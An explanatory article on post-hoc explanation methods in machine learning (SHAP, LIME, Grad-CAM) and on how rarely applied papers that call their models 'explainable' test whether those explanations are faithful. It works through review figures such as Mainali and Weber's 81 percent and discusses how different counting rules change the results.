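# "Explainable models" in applied AI papers and whether their post-hoc explanations are evaluated

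## What "explainable" means and what it would take to test an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a model produced a particular output. People need this help because a trained model often contains thousands or millions of internal numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation from input to output. Such a model is called a black-box model. One common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training.

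*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the demand for explanations to aims that nobody can fully express as a number to optimise, such as safety or freedom from discrimination. If a system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning serves those aims, though the check is less reliable if the explanation is inaccurate.

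In an invented but typical case, a hospital team trains a model on several thousand patient records to predict who will develop heart disease. The model combines hundreds of decision trees and predicts well on patients held back from training. The team then runs SHAP, a free software library, which draws a bar chart for each patient showing how much factors such as age, smoking and regular exercise raised or lowered the predicted risk. The team notes that the longest bars agree with what cardiologists already know, and publishes the work under a title that begins "An explainable machine learning model for". The paper reports the model's accuracy to three decimal places but no test of the charts.

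This is an application paper, which uses AI to solve a problem in some field. A method paper mainly contributes a new explanation method or a new way to test one. The bars on the chart are feature attributions, which are scores that a post-hoc method gives each input (a variable, a word or a pixel) for its contribution to the output. The "explainable model" in the title is a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation attached.

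### One word for two kinds of model

The team could instead have built an interpretable model, one simple enough by design for a person to follow how it reaches its output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model of three rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in the US justice system that needs more than 130 inputs. Anyone can read the three rules and dispute them. An explanation of a black box is separate from the model and may be wrong about it.

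Rudin keeps "interpretable" for the first arrangement and "explainable" for the second, but other authors do not. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Grad-CAM* that their heatmaps make existing deep networks "interpretable" without changing the networks, which is what Rudin denies. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability" for what its output means given the system's purpose. It also recommends describing why the system made a particular prediction as a way to improve interpretability, so by NIST's definition a SHAP chart would improve the quality that Rudin thinks a black box lacks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably.

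Usage in applied work is just as loose. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* and found that some authors called a model "transparent" because it was a small decision tree, while others used the word for a deep network with a heatmap added. Of these studies, 305 relied on post-hoc explanations, 21 used models that were interpretable by design, and 45 mixed the two. A reader who sees "explainable" in the title of a cancer-imaging paper should therefore expect a black-box model with post-hoc explanations.

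A model can also be called explainable even if its explanations are wrong. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, first requires an explainable system to supply some evidence or reasons for its outputs, whether or not the explanation is correct. Correctness is a separate principle. The hospital team has met the first principle but has not checked whether its explanations are correct.

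### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work

SHAP borrows its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as the players and the model's output for a single case as the payoff. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output given only the values of the inputs in a subset $S$. The attribution for input $i$ is then

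$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected output when input $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

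Suppose the hospital model has two inputs, the patient's age and whether they smoke. In this invented example, the expected risk is 10 percent when neither is known, 20 percent when only age is known, 16 percent when only smoking status is known, and 34 percent when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Age adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then smoking | 20 − 10 = 10 | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Smoking, then age | 34 − 16 = 18 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
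| Average | 14 | 10 |

Age gets 14 points and smoking gets 10, which together make up the whole rise of 24. Age alone adds 10 points and smoking alone adds 6. The other 8 appear only when both facts are included, and the rule splits them evenly. The chart doesn't show this, so a model in which age always added 14 points and smoking always added 10 would produce the same two bars.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this division meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output. An absent input must get zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the output once $v$ is fixed, but someone still has to choose and compute $v$. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so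 the software averages over substitute values, often assuming that the inputs are independent, which can mislead when they are correlated. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the sum from a sample or use shortcuts that suit one type of model.

LIME starts from a different idea: a function that is very complicated overall may be nearly a straight line close to any one point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to fit that line. Their procedure takes the case in question and makes thousands of altered copies, by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a picture. It runs the black box on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a small linear model to these results and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. This stand-in is a local surrogate model,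 and its coefficients are the feature attributions. In symbols, LIME picks

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ ranges over the simple candidates in $G$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error of $g$ as an imitation of $f$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity (in practice, a cap on the number of words or patches). Ribeiro and colleagues were open about the weak spot. If the black box bends sharply even near $x$, there may be no faithful linear surrogate to find. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing that figure to the user.

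Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, the image classifiers that pass a picture through successive layers of filters. The last such layer yields a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid whose values are high where some visual pattern is present. Selvaraju and colleagues asked how strongly the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, say "tumour", would respond to a small increase in each cell of each map. Averaging those gradients over the $Z$ cells of map $A^k$ gives the map a weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with all negative values set to zero:

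$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

In two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture and colours. The method discards negative values, which removes evidence against the class. Rudin has a more basic objection to heatmaps in general. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM partly to fix this problem, and in their examples its maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture do differ. Even so, a map of where the evidence is doesn't show how the network uses it.

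### Four things an explanation can be

An evaluation of an explanation is any test of the explanation itself rather than of the model's predictive accuracy. Such a test needs a target, and there are at least four possible targets.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors conflate the two. Conflating them can hide a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset, described by earlier researchers, in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If a model relied on that number but a chart showed age and smoking as the main factors, a cardiologist would approve of the chart even though it was false. A faithful chart would show the identification number at the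 top, which would look absurd to the cardiologist but would reveal the fault.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. The hospital team's remark that the chart agrees with medical knowledge therefore shows only that the chart is plausible. That agreement has some value, because an accurate model has probably picked up some real risk factors and a chart with none of them would be suspicious. But a chart can match what is known about cardiology without reflecting how the model works.

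Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, the random seed changes or the model is retrained. LIME may be unstable because its altered copies are random, so a second run draws different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by closeness made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treated the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Stability is easier to check than faithfulness but proves less, since a program that printed the same chart for every patient would be perfectly stable. Instability is not always a flaw either, because two retrained models may really use different inputs, and then their explanations should differ.

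An explanation is useful if it helps its user do a task better, but a useful explanation can still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may also reflect the system accurately and still be of little use to its audience.

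Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody can directly observe why a black box produced an output and compare that with the explanation. Researchers instead test it indirectly, for instance by erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. One way around this is a known-answer experiment, in which researchers know in advance which inputs the model relies on and can mark the attributions right or wrong.

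### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, now the standard one, sorts evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

The least demanding level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Researchers compute a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of terms in a surrogate model. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model. The difficulty is knowing which proxies to trust.

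Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The first task measures something close to plausibility, while the other two are more demanding because participants can get them wrong.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task or a close approximation, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures how well they do it, for example whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim add how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This level of evaluation is slow and expensive, but it comes closest to what a hospital would expect from a model described as "explainable".

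The scheme has become looser in medicine. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) defines application-grounded evaluation as assessment by experts in the field, such as cardiologists. By that definition, a cardiologist who looks at a heatmap and finds it sensible has performed an application-grounded evaluation. The original scheme would require the cardiologist to diagnose patients with the heatmap's help. Salih and colleagues also add a "literature-grounded" type, in which authors compare the explanation with earlier findings. The hospital team's remark about what cardiologists know might count as this type, though it tests only whether the explanation is plausible.

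### Why the model's accuracy does not count

Application papers nearly always report predictive accuracy, but high accuracy doesn't show that a model's explanations are correct. As Phillips and colleagues write, "Explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy." Predictive accuracy compares the model's outputs with what happened to the patients, and the explanation plays no part in that comparison. If the team replaced every SHAP chart with random bars, the accuracy would stay the same.

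High accuracy does not show that a model works for good reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it scored 94 percent on held-out messages. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. A second classifier, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6 percent) but better on the web pages (69.0 percent). Explanations can expose this kind of problem, but they need to be faithful to the model, because a chart full of sensible religious words would have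 hidden it.

Confusion on this point is common. In the cancer-imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, the quantitative measures offered as validation of the explanations mostly assessed the quality of the model's predictions.

Papers sometimes report a subtler measure, the rate at which a surrogate model's predictions agree with those of the black box. This measure does concern the explanation, but Rudin shows that it can also mislead. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, and make no explicit use of race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could match such a model's predictions quite well with a rule that cites race, and so give a false reason for them. Rudin believes this happened in public debate when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS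 itself depended on race.

### What method papers test and application papers inherit

The papers that introduced the three tools also tested them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of interpretable classifier on book and DVD reviews. The classifiers used at most ten features for any review, and because those features were known, the researchers could check LIME's explanations against them. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the features on average. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human intuition in user studies. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers to name the object a heatmap was meant to highlight. They succeeded 61 percent of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44 percent of the time with an older technique.

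Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much covering each patch changed the network's score, and checked whether Grad-CAM had ranked the same patches highly. The rank correlation was 0.254 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.168 for the older technique. This supports their claim to have improved on that technique, but it is weak evidence that a given heatmap on a given scan is right. The LIME result is also limited, because the classifiers in that experiment were simple and the tool's main purpose is to explain complex ones.

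Applied papers could reasonably leave such tests to method papers if an explanation method that works on product reviews and holiday photos also works on hospital records, with a different model and different inputs. Doctors don't revalidate a thermometer for each patient, and scientists use standard statistical procedures without proving them again. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that explanation methods transfer this reliably in general. They expect a method to be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, and they call for graded measures that would let users identify which. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a contribution to a particular application needs an evaluation in that application, or at least an experiment with people on a closely related task. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) found that 81 percent of the application papers it reviewed did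 not evaluate the explanation method.

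## The 2023 scoping review of 187 application papers

The 81 percent figure comes from Mainali and Weber, two researchers at Drexel University who had noticed that many researchers writing applied papers ran a popular explanation library and then called their model explainable. They hold that an explanation has to suit a particular user, domain and task, so a method must be tested again in each application even if it did well elsewhere. They asked how often researchers call a model explainable "simply because" they had used a feature-attribution method, without evaluating the explanations it generated. Anyone can check a paper for a missing evaluation, but "simply because" also implies why the researchers called their model explainable, which is harder to establish.

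Mainali and Weber's study is a scoping review, which maps the range of a literature instead of answering a narrow question from evidence screened for quality. They posted it as a preprint in July 2023, and the third version, dated 29 August 2023, has the same abstract and 81 percent figure.

### From 487 records to 187 papers

Mainali and Weber searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language application papers from January 2016 to December 2022. The search terms included "explainable", "interpretability" and "XAI", and each paper had to reference SHAP or LIME. The search returned 487 records, and they kept the 286 that were open access. They could not download five of these, which left 281 to read in full.

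The first author read all 281 papers and checked whether each applied an AI model to a problem, whether it called that model explainable or interpretable anywhere in the text, whether it used a post-hoc method, and whether it evaluated that method. The review excluded 94 papers and kept 187. Of the excluded papers, 32 were surveys, 28 were frameworks or tutorials, and 34 mentioned the word "explainable" but used no explanation method.

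The review counted a paper as evaluated if its authors had conducted "any qualitative or quantitative scientific experiment" to assess the quality of the attributions. Mainali and Weber give case studies, fidelity tests and computational evaluation using cross-validation as examples. Cross-validation is a little odd as an example, since it normally tests a model's predictions by holding back each part of the data in turn.

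This rule is generous because a paper can pass without involving users or checking against a known answer, even if its test went badly. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counts only tests with people and finds that 0.7 percent of XAI papers report one. The invented hospital team would probably fail even the generous rule because it ran no experiment. It might have passed if it had added a page about one patient's chart and called it a case study.

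### The result by method

Only 35 of the 187 papers (19 percent) evaluated their explanations. Mainali and Weber also sorted the papers by method, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Method in the paper | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Total | Share not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10 | 92 | 102 | 90% |
| LIME | 3 | 14 | 17 | 82% |
| Combination of methods, such as SHAP and LIME | 6 | 13 | 19 | 68% |
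| New method | 16 | 33 | 49 | 67% |
| All papers | 35 | 152 | 187 | 81% |

The new-method papers pull the overall figure down. They make up about a quarter of the sample but contribute 16 of the 35 evaluations. Mainali and Weber suspect that some of the 16 may exist mainly to introduce the new method, which would make them method papers in all but name. Without the whole group of 49, the share with no evaluation is 119 of 138, or 86 percent. That is the better figure for the practice at issue, in which a team takes an existing tool off the shelf and applies it to a problem. (Mainali and Weber also report that 64 percent of papers used SHAP or LIME without evaluation. These are the same 119 papers, as a share of all 187.)

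The six evaluations in the combination row compared explanations from different methods, such as SHAP and LIME. If two explanations of the same output conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, because SHAP and LIME both estimate an input's influence by varying or removing inputs and may make the same mistake. If these comparisons are not counted as tests, 125 of the 138 papers (91 percent) have none.

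The LIME row contains too few papers to compare with SHAP. Judging one paper differently would change LIME's share by six percentage points.

The review is also inconsistent about what the new-method papers proposed. Its table lists them as proposing new explanation methods, but its text describes the 16 whose explanations were evaluated as proposing new evaluation methods. The table is more likely to be right, because otherwise the other 33 papers would have proposed a way to test explanations and then tested none. Most of the papers that Mainali and Weber go on to describe also introduce ways to generate explanations. The label doesn't affect the 81 percent, but it does affect the case for setting the group aside, which depends on these papers having their own explanation methods to promote.

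### What the evaluating papers tested

Mainali and Weber give the most detail about the tests in the 16 new-method papers. Five of these papers measured the stability and faithfulness of their explanations in some way. Four measured fidelity, usually as how often a surrogate model agreed with the black box. Rudin showed that this measure can be misleading.

Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2021) developed a method to explain boosted models, which combine many weak classifiers into a strong one. Their explanations work like rules, each covering some of the cases. They measured coverage, the fraction of new cases that a user could try to classify after seeing an explanation, and precision, the fraction of those classifications that would be correct. A rule can reach perfect precision by covering a single case, so they also used a score that penalises small numbers:

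$$\frac{n+1}{m+K}$$

$m$ is the number of cases the rule covers, $n$ is the number of those it classifies correctly, and $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that covers one case and classifies it correctly scores 2/3 (0.67), while a rule that classifies 98 of 100 cases correctly scores 99/102 (0.97). Hatwell and colleagues called this score "stability", though it doesn't involve rerunning the explanation method to see whether the result changes.

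Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) tested image explanations by arranging pictures of different classes in a three-by-three grid. They took the network's score for one class at a time and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the picture of that class. A method that spread its attribution evenly over the grid would put one ninth on the correct picture. This is close to a known-answer experiment because the researchers know where each picture is, but they still have to assume that the network recognises the class from that picture and not from something elsewhere in the grid.

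Seven of the 16 papers produced something other than plain feature attributions, mostly counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to change for the model to give a different output. Three papers scored their counterfactuals on measures such as how many inputs had to change, how far the altered case was from the original, and what share of the counterfactuals reached the desired prediction. The last measure tests the explanation directly, because anyone can run the altered case through the model, while there is no equally simple check for a SHAP value.

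All 16 papers used numerical measures, and Mainali and Weber criticize the lack of qualitative work among them. They recommend interviews, focus groups and user observation, along with published scales for satisfaction and trust. So even when a paper tested its explanations, a reader usually cannot tell whether they would help the doctor or loan officer who has to use them.

### How far to trust the 81 percent

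The review's main weakness is that one person read the papers. *Scoping studies* (Levac, Colquhoun and O'Brien, 2010), which updated the method that Mainali and Weber followed, recommends that a team select the studies and extract the data. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) supports this advice. It gathered six studies of how accurately medical reviewers copy results out of papers. In one, a statistician found errors in half of the reviews checked. In another, two people working independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person verified. Reviewers' experience made little difference to their accuracy.

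Those errors mostly concerned numbers from clinical trials, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for such slips. But two careful readers could disagree about whether a passage amounts to an experiment on the explanations, and Mainali and Weber report no second reader and no measure of agreement. A lone reader seems more likely to overlook a short test in an appendix than to imagine one, so the 81 percent may be somewhat too high. Still, at least 59 of the 152 negative verdicts would have to be wrong to overturn the main finding that most papers lack an evaluation.

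The restriction to open-access papers removed 201 of the 487 records, or 41 percent. Nobody knows whether papers in subscription journals include evaluations of their explanations more often. If two thirds of the missing records had qualified, as with the papers Mainali read, the sample would have gained about 134 papers. If half of those had included an evaluation, a far higher rate than in the open-access papers, about 68 percent of the enlarged sample would have lacked one.

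The search also covered only two tools, SHAP and LIME. A study that drew Grad-CAM heatmaps on X-rays and mentioned neither tool could not enter the sample, so the review is of little use for medical imaging, where heatmaps are common. Even for SHAP and LIME the sample is small. By spring 2023 Google Scholar listed 12,740 citations of the paper that introduced SHAP. Many of those will not be application papers, but 487 records can only be a fraction of the relevant work. Mainali and Weber name this incompleteness as their main limitation. The small size would matter less if the sample were random, but it depended on search terms, a database and open access.

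If the 187 papers were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of papers reporting no test would be roughly 75 to 86 percent. For the 138 papers without a new method, it would be about 79 to 91 percent. Neither interval accounts for misread papers or for how the sample was chosen. It is safer to conclude that a large majority of open-access papers that applied SHAP or LIME up to 2022 reported no test of the results, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

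### Do authors think the tool is enough?

Mainali and Weber wanted to know whether authors call a model explainable because they assume that adding a post-hoc method is enough. Their count shows that tests are missing, but it does not establish that authors make this assumption. Authors may also leave out a test because they trust the tests in the method papers, lack the space or expertise, or mean very little by the word "explainable".

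This last possibility has some support in the literature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as an active characteristic of a model, covering any action or procedure intended to clarify its internal functions. Because this definition depends on intention, an author who adds a SHAP chart to clarify a model has met it, whether or not the chart is right, and can call the model explainable without any false belief about the chart. NIST's first principle similarly requires reasons but not correct ones. On this defence, "explainable" is a label like "annotated", meaning only that the paper contains explanations, whatever their quality.

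The way Mainali and Weber selected papers makes the defence more plausible. A paper qualified if it described its model as "explainable" or "interpretable" anywhere, so a paper that used the word once in passing counts the same as one that built a whole argument on the explanations.

Some papers clearly mean more than that. *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification*, a recent application paper from outside the sample, notes that people often criticise machine-learning models as black boxes, and applies SHAP "to address this limitation and enhance clinical trust". It also describes SHAP's attributions as "locally accurate", a technical term meaning that they add up to the model's output, but a clinician could easily take it to mean that someone had checked them.

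Other papers are more careful. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that SHAP values describe associations within the model and do not support causal claims. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume that changing a patient's embryo quality or age would change the outcome by the amount on the chart. Yet the paper also presents the SHAP values as transparent, patient-specific explanations on which clinicians can base individual counselling. That counselling depends on the chart describing the model correctly, which the warning does not address. The paper takes this for granted, even though it notes that several of its predictors are correlated, a condition under which SHAP can mislead.

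Mainali and Weber also argue that papers without evaluations mislead readers by suggesting that existing libraries have solved the problem of explaining models. This criticism does not depend on what an author believes. A doctor who reads "explainable" in a title and trusts the charts can be misled whether the author used the word carelessly or mistakenly believed it was accurate.

### What evidence would separate the two readings

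Finding out what authors mean would require recording what they claim for their explanations as well as whether they test them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for business research, examining the sentences that interpreted results in 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It accepted statements about the model, such as "Feature X increases the predicted probability", but not statements about customers, such as "Feature X increases customer churn", which SHAP alone cannot support. It classed 42.5 percent of the papers as making claims of the second kind. In leading journals the figure was 16.1 percent (9 of 56 papers), which implies about 54 percent in the rest of the sample.

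The defence that authors claim little does not fit these papers. Someone who uses a SHAP chart to tell managers what drives churn is treating the chart as evidence. The coding was also meant to be strict. Wang and colleagues compared human judgements with those of a language model, GPT-5.2, and re-examined the papers on which they differed. GPT-5.2 could label a paper as misuse only if the paper drew practical recommendations from the explanations and nowhere limited its claims to the model being explained. The label also required a severity of 4, but the scale in the published instructions stops at 3, so this part of the procedure is unclear.

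However, Wang and colleagues checked whether papers treated explanations of a model as findings about the world, while the dispute over "explainable" is mostly about whether the explanations describe the model accurately. A paper containing the claim "the model relied mainly on age" would pass their check even if the model had relied on something else and nobody had tested the claim. The 57.5 percent of papers outside their problematic group therefore include an unknown number that present untested explanations as faithful.

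Authors also make unsupported claims about models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. In the two-input hospital example, age's 14 points were its share of the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average, so they don't imply that another year of age would add 14 points. The list shows that such errors occur but doesn't include a count of them.

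A count would need rules for judging how strong a claim is, and readers who apply them consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a possible template. It takes 186 claims from research on how models work internally and records the gap between the strength of the causal conclusion each claim implies and the strength the method allows. Such judgements are difficult. One language model classified 34 percent of the claims as overclaims, and another classified 50.5 percent. For claims in applied papers, agreement among the annotators was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

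At least two readers could apply the same approach to each of Mainali and Weber's 187 papers. They would note whether the paper says its charts show what the model relied on, whether it warns that the charts may be wrong, and whether any recommendation depends on them. If authors use "explainable" loosely, most of the 152 papers without an evaluation should make few claims about the charts, and deleting the charts should not change their conclusions. If authors think running the tool is enough to explain a model, many of those papers should state without a caveat what the model used and then base recommendations on it.

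Even this would not show why an author left out the test, which researchers can learn only by asking. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 23.5 percent said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, but 44.1 percent named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty. Someone who doesn't know how to check may doubt the chart and publish it anyway.

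## Reviews of single fields and how the counting rule changes the result

Reviewers also differ over what counts as checking an explanation. Mainali and Weber required some kind of experiment and found none in 81 percent of the papers they reviewed. Reviews of single fields use other rules, and in their data the share of papers with untested explanations ranges from 5 to 100 percent, depending on the rule.

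Three rules cover most of this range. Under a loose rule, a paper passes if its authors comment on whether the explanation makes sense, for instance by noting that it agrees with earlier research. A middle rule requires either a computed measure of the explanation or the judgement of an outside expert. A strict rule requires a test of faithfulness. The invented hospital team remarked that its SHAP charts matched what cardiologists know, so its paper passes only the loose rule.

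### Intrusion detection: 5 percent or 96 percent

In *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks*, Ogunseyi, Thiyagarajan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 129 studies, published between 2018 and 2025, of intrusion detection systems that used deep learning with some form of explanation. These systems monitor network traffic and flag likely attacks on the "internet of things", which includes connected cameras, sensors and household appliances.

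The review sorts the studies into five categories. Seven studies gave no evidence that their explanations were correct or useful. In 117, the researchers looked at the explanations themselves and made claims about which inputs mattered. Five used what the review calls rigorous metrics, such as faithfulness or stability. No study had security analysts assess the explanations in a controlled evaluation, and none tested the explanations in real security work.

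Ogunseyi and colleagues count the researchers' own inspection as evaluation, so they report that 94.6 percent of the 129 studies included some form of evaluation, "subjective or objective". This leaves about 5 percent untested. If that inspection does not count, the untested share rises to 124 of 129, or 96 percent.

The higher figure is the better description because, according to the review, the most common justification in the 117 studies was a statement that one feature had the greatest impact and another the least. Such a statement only restates the chart. Every SHAP chart has a longest bar, even one made from random numbers, so researchers could write the same statement however poor the explanation was. Ogunseyi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and add that a feature may rank first because it is correlated with others or because of a limitation in the explanation method.

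The data make inspection harder still. Twenty-seven of the studies used the NSL-KDD benchmark and 24 used UNSW-NB15. Both represent conventional computer networks and lack the kinds of traffic that connected devices produce. A feature may separate attacks from normal traffic in a benchmark partly because of how it was assembled. A researcher who finds that feature reasonable could be accepting a quirk of the data, and an analyst who handles real alerts would be better able to notice.

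### Cardiology and the comparison with earlier literature

Salih and colleagues searched four databases in August 2023, with no limit on the year of publication, and kept 213 of 501 papers that applied an explanation method to heart data. They found no evaluation of the explanations in 92 papers (43 percent). Another 79 compared the explanations with earlier publications, 27 used a computed measure and 23 consulted experts. A few papers appear in more than one group.

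The result for cardiology depends on whether the 79 comparisons with the literature count as evaluation. Forty-seven papers used a computed measure or experts, including three that used both. The other 166, or 78 percent, fail the middle rule. That is close to Mainali and Weber's figure, although they used a different sample and a rule that also required an experiment.

One argument for counting the comparisons is that earlier studies record what specialists have learned, often from many more patients than one application paper can gather, and consulting them is cheaper than convening a panel of cardiologists. Salih and colleagues regard the comparison as close to expert evaluation for this reason, and want more papers to make it. But they also think it should only supplement other tests. Their own results suggest a reason, since only one of the papers they reviewed reported an explanation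 that contradicted earlier findings.

That paper, by Aufiero and colleagues, concerned congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's rhythm. The researchers trained a network on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and used Grad-CAM to see which part of the trace mattered. Grad-CAM highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. Nobody had reported this for the condition before, and Salih and colleagues describe it as a novel finding. They may be right, but Grad-CAM may also have highlighted the wrong part of the trace, or the network may have learned something peculiar to its training data. Comparison with the literature cannot separate these possibilities, and no result can count against an explanation if agreement is treated as confirmation and disagreement as discovery.

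A record with almost no failures could mean that nearly all the explanations are correct or that the check is easy to pass. Salih and colleagues offer the second reason. Conditions such as heart failure have many causes, so two explanation methods can give conflicting answers for the same condition and both match something in the literature. A match is therefore weak evidence that either explanation is correct.

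The choice of inputs makes agreement even easier. Suppose 15 of the hospital team's 20 inputs are known risk factors, as could easily happen when a team picks its inputs from the medical literature. A broken program that ranked the inputs at random would still place at least three known risk factors in its top five 93 percent of the time. Suppose also that the team counts at least three of the top five as agreement, and that a reader starts out thinking the chart is as likely to be random as right. Even if a correct chart always passes this test, a pass should raise the reader's estimate that the chart is right from 50 percent to only 52 percent.

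In practice the check may be weaker than this, because researchers choose which earlier papers to cite and, as Salih and colleagues note, may pick findings that agree with their charts and leave out the others. Researchers may also drop a chart before publication if it disagrees with every earlier finding they can locate, which would help explain the missing contradictions.

Comparing an explanation with the literature also tests only whether it is plausible, since earlier papers describe heart disease and not the team's model. The comparison is most useful when the explanation disagrees with the literature. If a patient's identification number appeared at the top of the chart, for example, the team would have good reason to inspect both the model and the chart.

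### What the experts and computed measures in cardiology tested

Of the 47 cardiology papers that pass the middle rule, 23 used experts. Most of these do not say how many took part, and four relied on one person. In the strongest example, Pičulin and colleagues predicted how patients with a thickened heart muscle would fare over ten years and had 13 medical experts, with an average of 16 years' experience, assess the SHAP explanations. Salih and colleagues also mention that physicians and other clinicians co-wrote papers with expert evaluation. Some of the experts may therefore have been judging their own work, in which case 78 percent is too low for a rule that requires an outsider.

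In 11 of the 23 papers, the explanations fully matched what the experts expected, and in the other 12 they partly matched. This is again evidence of plausibility. Expert review gave a partly unfavorable result about half the time, whereas comparison with the literature almost always ended in agreement.

The 27 computed measures also vary in what they test. Huynh and colleagues calculated how much of a heatmap fell inside the lungs on a chest X-ray, which tests whether it highlights a sensible place. Karri and colleagues compared the order of features in a SHAP chart with the coefficients of a separate logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and found a partial match. But the regression may use the same inputs differently from the original model, so neither agreement nor disagreement would establish whether SHAP described the original model correctly.

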